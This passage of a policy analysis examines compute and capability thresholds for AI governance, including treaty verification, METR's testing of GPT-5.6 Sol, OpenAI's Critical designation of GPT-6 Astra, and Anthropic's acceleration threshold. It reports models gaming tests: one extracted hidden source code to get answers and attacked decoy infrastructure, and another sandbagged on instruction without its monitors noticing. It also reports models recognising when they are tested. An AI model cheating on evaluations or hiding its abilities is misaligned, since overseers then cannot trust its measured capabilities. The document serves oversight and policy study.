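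The limit of 16 is a compromise. A smaller limit would leave less room for secret training but would be harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would exceed the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues expect even this limit to be challenging to enforce, and say a later revision might have to lower it to eight.

### Checking the count

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examined how one state could check another's compliance without stealing its models. Their study, a RAND working paper that had not yet been through formal peer review, drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews. An inspector has to confirm four things:

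- that the declared training runs happened as described
- that those runs complied with the rules
- that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work
- that no large undeclared clusters exist

A violator needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence, each able in principle to cover all four points.

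Every layer works better with a register of chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would inventory its covered clusters within 120 days, update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until someone certified their destruction. Inspectors could then trace random samples from the factory to the data centre. Registers and inspections establish where chips are but not how they are used.

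New chips are relatively easy to register because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Existing chips are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could probably do better.

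Chips can provide evidence of what they ran. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for each piece of work, recording the code and data that produced a given model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector run a test on a model without seeing the model itself. Several chip designers already offer versions of these features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot with Anthropic. The obstacle is security, since Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. A flaw in the hardware may be impossible to repair, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues think robust versions are two to five years away.

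Network taps don't require trusting the chip. Devices that both sides have inspected would record samples of the data passing between chips, and analysts would look for traffic that the declared work doesn't explain. This could expose a second, undeclared run on a declared cluster. Taps between server racks could be added to existing equipment, but they would capture only part of the traffic. Complete coverage would require redesigning hardware next to the chips. Analysts also still lack a reliable way to show that a recording matches a declared run and nothing else.

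A further layer combines sensors with analysis of the declared work. Inspectors would rerun random segments of a training run on secure computers and check whether the results approximately matched. Power meters would show whether the cluster had used more electricity than the declared work needed. Together these methods come closest to auditing a FLOP count, but neither is ready. Researchers have found ways to fake the records of a training run, and tests to catch such fakes are still under development. Power readings also have a margin of error, so a small undeclared run could go undetected.

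Whistleblower programmes need little new technology and could start soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a large secret training run would probably involve many people who could report it. Baker and colleagues suggest financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer or government could not easily silence someone. A small, loyal and closely watched team could still keep a secret, and automation may reduce the number of people involved.

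Interviews may catch people who would never volunteer information. Inspectors can compare the accounts of several employees about the same cluster, and a large group may struggle to keep a false story consistent. Nobody knows how often this would work. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can use informants, intercepted communications and hacking to look for violations without the other side's cooperation. These agencies already exist, and smaller states could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since both have reason to. However, the agencies' evidence is difficult to share, so a country that trusted neither American nor Chinese intelligence would have little basis for accepting an accusation.

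The layers differ most in readiness. States could use the three that depend on people fairly soon to gain at least some assurance, but Baker and colleagues expected violators to be able to circumvent the technical ones until research had advanced substantially. They counted $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading approach and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related work. Until the technology exists, the draft by Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch off any cluster whose activity inspectors cannot establish, and inspectors to verify that it stays off.

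### Finding hidden clusters

Baker and colleagues designed their layers for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, a far larger scale than a cluster of 16. The gap matters most for undeclared clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten examined what such a facility would look like from outside if its owner did not try to hide it. The running times below again assume 40 percent utilisation.

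| H100s | Power use | Visible signs | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |

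Satellites can usually find facilities with 10,000 H100s or more, but detection falls off sharply below that. A facility with 10,000 H100s would need three days to exceed the prohibition threshold proposed by Scher and colleagues, but eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Satellite searches could therefore help enforce a high threshold fairly well, but enforcing a low one would depend on registers, informants and intelligence.

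The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study. In a small sample, its image classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Intelligence agencies may do better, though deliberate concealment would make their work harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They estimate that roughly a million chips may be unaccounted for worldwide, which puts a loose upper limit on the largest secret cluster.

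### How a fixed line loses its value

As algorithms improve, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, according to a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If the yearly improvement is *g*, a line that starts at 10^25 must move as follows to keep covering the same capability:

line after *t* years = 10^25 ÷ *g*^*t*

| Years after the start | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
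|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

At the threefold rate, it takes about two years and one month before 10^24 FLOP can achieve what took 10^25 FLOP at the start. A model trained just under an unchanged threshold could then be as capable as one trained with ten times that compute at the start. If progress were sixfold, the same tenfold gain would take under sixteen months. The thousandfold spread among the treaty proposals equals a little over six years of progress at the slower rate.

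Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of average improvement. A revision schedule based on the average would have fallen behind at once. A rate measured on general language skill also may not hold for a particular danger, such as help with a weapon.

If a compute threshold keeps falling, violations eventually become too small to detect. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a treaty's 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years to keep pace. Scher and colleagues therefore propose also restricting research on more efficient algorithms, which they acknowledge is controversial. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent a given capability indefinitely. They would use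 verification to oversee the most advanced models while societies prepare defences, a more modest aim that a compute threshold could serve for some years.

### What the count leaves out

The formula of six operations per parameter per token describes a model learning from existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer then trains it on the attempts that score well. If the developer trains on only one attempt in four, generating the attempts takes eight operations for every six used in training on them, so a count that left out generation would miss more than half of the compute. A legal definition can include generation, but the total may still be a poor guide to capability, since a modest amount of reinforcement learning can greatly improve some skills.

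Developers can also improve a model's performance without adding to its training compute by using more compute when the model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer before answering. Scher and colleagues regard this kind of scaling as an early sign that training limits could become less effective. If the index included use-time compute, a popular but harmless model would accumulate a huge total just by answering many people.

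Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model inherits some of the larger one's ability without repeating its training, so its own training compute can be low. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this still omits the compute used to train the larger model, which is most of the total. Counting all of that compute would put many small, weak models over the threshold.

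A developer can also split a project into several runs, sites or companies, each below the threshold. Rules usually address this by counting all the training that contributed to a model and treating companies under common control as one. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on training methods that work across scattered, unmonitored machines. Such rules work fairly well against projects divided only on paper. Secret cooperation between separate companies is harder to detect, and inspectors would probably learn of it from people before they found evidence by monitoring chips.

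### A first filter, and a line that moves

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept these criticisms and still want one, because compute can be estimated before a model exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by capability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the AI Act's recitals make the same point, saying that training takes considerable planning, so providers should know beforehand that they will cross the threshold.

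This is a good argument for using compute to decide which models need closer examination, since a false trigger then leads only to unnecessary testing, but a weaker one for a prohibition, where a false trigger would stop a useful project. Those who favour a prohibition can reply that by the time test results are available, the dangerous model already exists. Whether that is intolerable depends on how likely a model is to do harm before anyone deploys it, which can't be determined from compute figures.

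A compute threshold used as a filter also needs revision, and whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the EU's threshold should single out the most advanced models. When the Commission published this, training such a model cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies did so. To keep singling out the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as developers use more compute. If the purpose is to catch a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. The Act lets the Commission change the number by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but doesn't give a formula. California requires a state department to make recommendations each year, but the legislature may ignore them.

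The draft by Scher and colleagues allows quicker changes. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless approved by a council on which the United States and China each have a veto. This suits emergencies, but for ordinary drift, a formula agreed beforehand leaves less to bargain over, provided that someone independent measures the rate of progress. Otherwise, developers could choose how to measure it after they knew the result, as Argentina could when choosing its base year.

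The following example combines these points for a compute threshold used as a filter. If records are missing, it counts chips as if they ran at full speed, which would give 2.5 times the true count for a developer whose chips ran at 40 percent of full speed.

> A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it and any earlier version of it, including reinforcement learning and the generation of attempts and synthetic data. It includes work by other companies under common control or by agreement with the developer. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A developer that expects to cross it must notify the measurer at least 30 days before training starts and state its estimate and method. The measurer, which the developer may neither choose nor dismiss, calculates the total from both the model's design and the chip records, and uses the higher result. If records are missing, the measurer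 assumes that every chip assigned to the project ran at its peak speed throughout. A developer whose model crosses the threshold may not release it, or use it internally beyond testing, until the measurer has received the results of the agreed capability tests. Each January the measurer divides the threshold by the past year's improvement in training efficiency, using a method fixed in the annex, or by three if it has no reliable figure. The threshold may not fall below 10^23 FLOP. Once it falls below 10^24, the parties must agree within six months on another index to decide which models need testing. The measurer may require the same tests for a model below the threshold if it publishes evidence that the model's capabilities match those of models above it.

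## Capability thresholds

Compute can be used to select which models need testing. A capability threshold then specifies which test results call for a response. It is harder to draft than a compute threshold because "able to carry out a serious cyberattack" has no natural unit. Drafters have to build their own index, working from the outcome they fear to something a tester can measure.

### From a feared outcome to a reading

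Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses the word tripwire for a capability that should set off strong and possibly costly protections. A good tripwire meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible threat model, an account of how a widely available model with this capability would endanger society.
- The protections could be difficult or slow to put in place. Developers can adopt easy ones straight away, without an if-then commitment.
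- Without protections, there is a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.
- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might appear fairly soon.

Karnofsky proposes six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the others concern persuasion and AI research. He presents them as a starting point, without a full analysis of the damage each capability could do. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

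One of the cyber tripwires, for example, is AI that dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable new software flaws and exploits (ways of using a flaw to break in). The 2017 NotPetya attack relied largely on two exploits and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Karnofsky thinks the damage could plausibly reach tens of billions of dollars a year if exploits like these became far more common and defenders could not keep up. He considers the case for this tripwire weaker than for some of the others, and notes that software makers might be the main users of such AI, finding and fixing flaws before attackers do.

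The next step is what Karnofsky calls a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. Here, a developer would give security researchers early access to the model and see whether they found and exploited flaws much faster. A precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked recent physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

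Limit tests are slow and expensive, so testers mostly use cheaper proxies. A proxy can rule out a danger only if any model that could pass the limit test would also pass the proxy. For example, a model that can't write an exploit for a flaw someone has already described is unlikely to find and exploit a new one. Once models pass the proxies, testers have to run harder tests. A model that passes the limit test might still fail in the real world, but no practical test could show that. At that point, Karnofsky would assume that the capability may well be present and act accordingly.

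The chain also needs a safety margin, because a model can improve between tests and attackers may get more out of it than the testers did. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. A simple way to set one is

alert level = danger level ÷ (growth between tests × gain from better elicitation)

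Suppose that the danger begins when a model can do tasks that take a person 40 hours, that the length of tasks models can do doubles every four months, and that attackers can get a model to do tasks twice as long as testers can. If tests are six months apart, task length grows 2.8-fold between them, so the alert should be set at about 7 hours. With monthly tests, it could be set at about 17 hours.

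When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level. If Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, its response may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly set, but it also lets the company change a threshold after seeing that a model has reached it.

### What the companies wrote

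The companies' thresholds differ in how much they leave to the tester's judgment. The table gives OpenAI's wording from September 2026 and the Google and Anthropic wording that Karnofsky quoted in 2024. Google and Anthropic have since revised their policies. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

| Threshold | Wording | Left to the tester |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level for cyber | Can develop working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | How many systems are "many", and which ones are hardened |
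| Google, biological weapons, 2024 | Can go as far as "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic, deliberate misuse, 2024 | Access would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks | How large an increase is substantial |

OpenAI's wording is the easiest of the three to test. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and a tester can check whether it works. The other two compare what people can do with and without the model, so a tester needs a control group and a fixed baseline. If the baseline includes other AI models already on the market, a large gain in ability can go unnoticed when it happens in small steps. Suppose a novice's chance of success rises from 5 percent to 8, 11 and then 14 over three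 models. If the baseline stayed at 5 percent, the second model would cross a five-point threshold. If the baseline moved up with each model, none of them would cross it, despite a total rise of nine points.

Google's 2026 framework defines its critical levels as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. For some dangers, it also adds lower "tracked" levels that call for proportionate protections. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

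### How the protocol decides the result

Even when a threshold is worded exactly, the test result depends on the tools the model gets, the time and money it may spend, and the scoring rules. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50 percent time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks the model has a 50 percent chance of completing, not how long the model can run.

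GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
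| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the longest tasks would take a person about a day, so 270 hours is far longer than any task in the test. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

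The right way to score cheating depends on the threat model. A model that steals the answer has failed if the index is a proxy for useful software work, but the theft may be the most relevant result if the index is a proxy for the ability to break into computers. A contract should therefore specify, before the test, how cheating will be scored and which threat justifies that rule.

The result can also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two testers could therefore get different results even if they used the same tasks and scoring rule.

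To compare models fairly, a tester would give each the same harness, but a test for a danger threshold should use the best harness an attacker could plausibly build or obtain. For a model on public sale, that may be close to the developer's own. Google's framework similarly aims to test a model with the kind of software and computing that people are likely to build around it.

### Which figure has to cross the line

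Even with a settled protocol, the measurement has a margin of error. A decision rule can compare the threshold with the estimate or with the lower or upper end of the interval. On METR's standard scoring, a rule that uses the estimate would trigger a response at any threshold up to 11.3 hours. That limit would be 5 hours for a rule that uses the lower end and 40 hours for one that uses the upper end. The next table applies a hypothetical threshold of 24 hours to all three treatments of cheating.

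| Treatment of cheating | Rule uses the lower end | Rule uses the estimate | Rule uses the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Discard | Not met | Met | Met |
| Count as successes | Unknown | Met | Met |

The choice of rule is a judgement about which error is worse. As with the cost formula for placing a threshold, a response is worthwhile if

chance that the danger is present > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

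If a 95 percent interval is read as a range of probable values, there is a 2.5 percent chance that the true value lies above the upper end and the same chance that it lies below the lower end. Using the upper end to decide whether a threshold has been crossed makes sense if a miss is about 39 times as bad as a false alarm. Using the point estimate treats the two errors as equally bad. Using the lower end makes sense only if a false alarm is about 39 times as bad as a miss. That is hard to defend for a catastrophe, though it might suit a court deciding whether to fine a developer.

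The parties can also use the formula directly. If the upper half of METR's first interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true time horizon had about a 12 percent chance of being over 24 hours. At that probability, a response is worthwhile if a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

The rule also affects how precisely a developer will want to test. A rule based on the lower end of the interval rewards imprecise testing, because a wider interval starts lower. A rule based on the upper end gives the developer a reason to pay for more precision. If more tasks had narrowed METR's interval to 8–16 hours, it would no longer have met the 24-hour threshold under any of the three rules.

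However, no such rule covers the choice of protocol. An interval measures random error once the scoring is fixed. METR's estimate of 71 hours and the estimate of 11.3 hours each lie outside the other's interval.

### OpenAI applies its threshold to Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires protections before release for a model that reaches the High level, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyber. OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions, including during training.

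"Cannot rule out" works much like a rule based on the upper end of an interval, because the developer acts while the capability is only a possibility. The International AI Safety Report (2026) records that several other companies also used this standard in 2025, releasing models with stronger safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. But the standard has no numerical threshold, so a developer that is easily reassured can rule out the danger sooner.

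On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. Both announcements worded the threshold the same way, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in between that the company was rewriting the framework.

The strongest published evidence came from expert-led tests. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it chained several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. However, the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have had more evidence than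 it published. If not, it interpreted the threshold cautiously, which was probably the right way to err.

OpenAI also made the designation largely on its own. It wrote the threshold, ran the tests and declared that the model had crossed it. In the same announcement, it judged its safeguards good enough for release, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI had reasons to avoid a Critical label, which delays a product and invites scrutiny, although the label also advertises what the model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had raised concerns about the cyber thresholds in particular and argued that the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked.

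In August, OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test what Astra could do. The announcement of the designation included no results from these groups, so readers could not compare OpenAI's assessment with an independent one.

OpenAI published a test that used decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure, without being asked, instead of doing its task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. The test measures a model's tendency to attack, but the threshold concerns its capability. OpenAI had also focused Astra's training on staying within its authorised scope, so a test of similar behaviour may have made it look safer than it is.

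### When a score stops being informative

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer measure how capable they are. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. A perfect score shows that a model can do the hardest task in the set, but not how much more it could do. OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that the answers may have been in the training data. It built a replacement test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

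Under-elicitation produces the opposite error, a score that is too low. Besides a poor harness, a common cause is too few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
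| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts will usually see no success, but an attacker who makes a thousand will almost certainly get at least one. This matters most when success is easy to recognise. An attacker knows at once whether an exploit works, but someone trying to make a pathogen can't easily run a thousand attempts and pick out the one that worked. Google's framework calls for conservative tests because outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting dangerous capabilities than Google does.

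A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The International AI Safety Report found in February 2026 that some models could already do this. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment to a substantial degree. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating intentions in its written reasoning. OpenAI did not report that Astra chose to hide its abilities without being instructed to, which would be a very different finding. Still, a low score from such a model is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from an older one.

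### Perplexity as a shared index

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an index that avoids task-based tests almost entirely. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests tying shared limits on development to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a model crosses the threshold when its perplexity falls below it.

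OpenAI measures the logarithm of perplexity on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at around 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree to stop at a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

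Unlike a training-compute threshold, a perplexity threshold doesn't have to fall every year to keep up with better algorithms. When those algorithms make a model more capable without extra compute, they usually improve its predictions too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who made roughly this argument but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric. Mowshowitz considered it a good candidate for one measure among several.

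Pachocki himself lists serious weaknesses. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular danger, and it doesn't register gains from a better harness or from letting a model reason before it answers. Developers also use different data. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, points out that outsiders cannot verify figures based on OpenAI's internal code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from the head of Microsoft's AI division that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. It also notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

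A developer could also game the unit by using longer tokens, which would make its model appear further from the limit. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a log-perplexity of 1.0, the second has 1.25, because its total error is the same but is divided among fewer tokens. Measuring the error per character on the same secret text for every model would prevent this, but an outside party would need to hold the text.

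OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since endorsed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a series of capability thresholds based on perplexity "alongside other evaluations", with proof of adequate safeguards required at each. Perplexity would be most useful as an early warning that a model needs new tests, since it can fall before anyone knows which new abilities to look for.

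### Outside testers, bounties and expiry dates

A wider margin is the simplest protection against a score that is too low, but it also delays more harmless models. Better elicitation reduces the uncertainty in the score. Outside testers can try methods the developer's staff missed, provided they get the same access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safeguards and let it see the model's unedited reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. If two competent testers get different scores under the agreed conditions, the higher should normally count, since an attacker needs only one method that works. Someone should repeat the higher result before it counts, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

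A developer or government could also pay a bounty to anyone who shows that a model has the capability, using a safe substitute for the real task. This would attract people whom no testing contract would have reached. The bounty would have to compete with what other buyers would pay for a working exploit. For biological weapons, it should be open only to vetted specialists. A successful claim is strong evidence that the model has the capability, but an unclaimed bounty is little evidence that it doesn't unless many skilled people are known to have tried.

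Test results also need an expiry date. A model that scores below the threshold at release can cross it later without retraining if someone builds a better harness. The test questions become outdated too. One remedy, suggested by OpenAI's set of recent browser flaws, is to regularly draw new ones from problems that were unpublished when the model was trained.

Google fully assesses a new model's capabilities before its first external release and runs lighter checks on later versions. The full assessment comes too late for a danger that arises inside the company before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that since the summer of 2026, the company's models have had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

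The clause below covers a cyber capability and uses the upper end of the interval. Two successful break-ins would meet its threshold in a test with 30 target systems, but it would take 12 in a test with 100. A developer confident that its model's cyber capability is limited therefore has a reason to ask for a larger test.

This threshold concerns a model's ability to break into a fully updated, well-protected computer system, without human help, through a flaw unknown to the system's maker. The measurer tests the exact version of the model the developer intends to use or release, with its refusals and blocking filters switched off. The measurer selects 30 target systems and keeps the list secret. The model works on a sealed copy of each, with a command line, a debugger and either the developer's harness or the measurer's, whichever scored higher on practice systems. It has ten attempts at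 each system and may use up to $2,000 of computing per attempt. A system counts as broken if the measurer can repeat at least one of the attacks on a clean copy. If the model succeeds by exploiting a fault in the test, the measurer repairs the fault and reruns the attempt, or counts the original attempt as a success if a rerun is impossible. The threshold is met if the upper end of the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the share of systems broken is 20 percent or more. Until a valid test shows otherwise, it also counts as met if the developer withholds this access or the measurer publishes evidence that the model held back. Either party may have a second measurer, named in the annex, repeat the test within 30 days, and the higher result stands. A result expires after six months, or earlier if the list leaks or a new harness raises the model's score on the practice systems by more than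 a tenth. Once the threshold is met, the developer may not release the model or use it outside a sealed environment until the protections in the annex are in place. The measurer reports every flaw the model finds to the maker of the affected system.

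## A threshold put to the test: AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic

Most capability thresholds concern what a single model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has one for how fast the company's models are improving. Anthropic intends it to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors that speed up the work further. In November 2026, METR published an outside measurement that was almost exactly at the threshold, so whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on details of wording.

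### The wording

Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect from 8 July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other, disputed one is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic itself determines whether either condition is met. The table sets out the main terms of the acceleration test.

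| Wording | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "double the rate of progress" | One year brings as much progress in overall AI capabilities as two years would at the baseline rate | Which index to use, and whether the estimate or one end of its interval must reach two |
| "observe or expect" | A forecast of doubling is enough | How far ahead the forecast may look |
| "the rate we'd expect" | The pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | How to estimate a pace that nobody can observe |
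| "fastest rate of extended progress" | The best past pace, over at least three model generations, before AI helped significantly | When AI's help became significant |
| "substantially attributable" | Automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity | How much is substantial |
| "even greater acceleration" | If the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up further | What evidence would show this |

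The new pace must be double both the expected pace and the past pace. The threshold doesn't state how long the new pace must last, because the minimum of three model generations applies only to the past pace. OpenAI's threshold for faster AI research does require the new pace to last for several months.

Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. On the same baseline, a year at 1.9 times the normal rate would bring about a 65-fold gain (9^1.9).

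Anthropic has changed this threshold several times. In the March 2025 version, the baseline was the average rate of progress from early 2018 to early 2024, which Anthropic estimated at 35-fold a year, so crossing the threshold would have required about a thousandfold gain in one year. The February 2026 version used a similar phrase that could have meant doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic acknowledged this ambiguity in April and chose the rate of progress. Doubling productivity may increase the rate of progress by much less, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers.

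The July revision addressed a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to 45 percent of its old rate without AI, but AI kept it at the old rate. Progress would then be more than twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that such a case would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. That follows from the threshold's purpose, but it also means that a very capable AI researcher can fail to meet the threshold if progress slows for other reasons. Anthropic made the change five weeks before METR's assessment began, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

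### Readings from February to October

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, one of the regular assessments its policy requires, argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable model. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

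METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. METR still accepted the conclusion about risk because its own tests supported it and there were no public reports of the model automating a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the conclusion did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model.

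That model made the pace of progress harder to judge. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of its results on Anthropic's own capability index, estimates a speed-up of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on where the break between the old trend and the new one is placed. A single strong model at the end of a series can create this uncertainty because there are few later points to show whether it began a trend or was a one-off jump.

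Anthropic stated publicly in its August Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version that METR read was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

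The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it found that those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold", apparently the one for automated research.

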